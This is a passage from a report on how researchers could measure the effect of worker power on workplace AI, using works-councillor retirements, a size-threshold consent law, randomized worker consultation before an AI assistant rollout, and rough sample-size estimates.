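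Strong unions may have pushed some employers onto the high road years ago, so comparing the four groups would not be enough. Researchers need changes in worker power that the employer did not cause. *Worker Representatives* (Budde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2025) uses the retirement of works councillors as one such change. According to the University of Bonn (2025), the researchers studied companies where the share of blue-collar workers on the council rose after an election or when someone retired. Involuntary job losses fell and wages did not change. A councillor's retirement date has little to do with the company's plans for software, so researchers could use the same method to study AI.

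Retirements change who sits on the council but not its legal rights. A new law that gave workers a right of consent over AI only at sites above a certain size would provide a stronger test. Sites just above and just below that size should otherwise be similar, so researchers could compare them to estimate the law's effect, and see whether it differs between high-road and low-road employers.

Consultation would be easier to test. A company introducing an AI assistant at many sites could choose half of them at random and ask workers there to help set the rules before it goes live. Researchers would then compare output, resignations and the number of the assistant's suggestions that workers reject. This would measure the effect of consulting workers but not of giving them power, because the company could still overrule them.

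Any of these studies would need many sites. By a rough calculation, detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of sites where agents can overrule the software would take about 180. Testing whether an effect of that size appears only at low-road employers would take about four times as many, more than almost any single company could provide.
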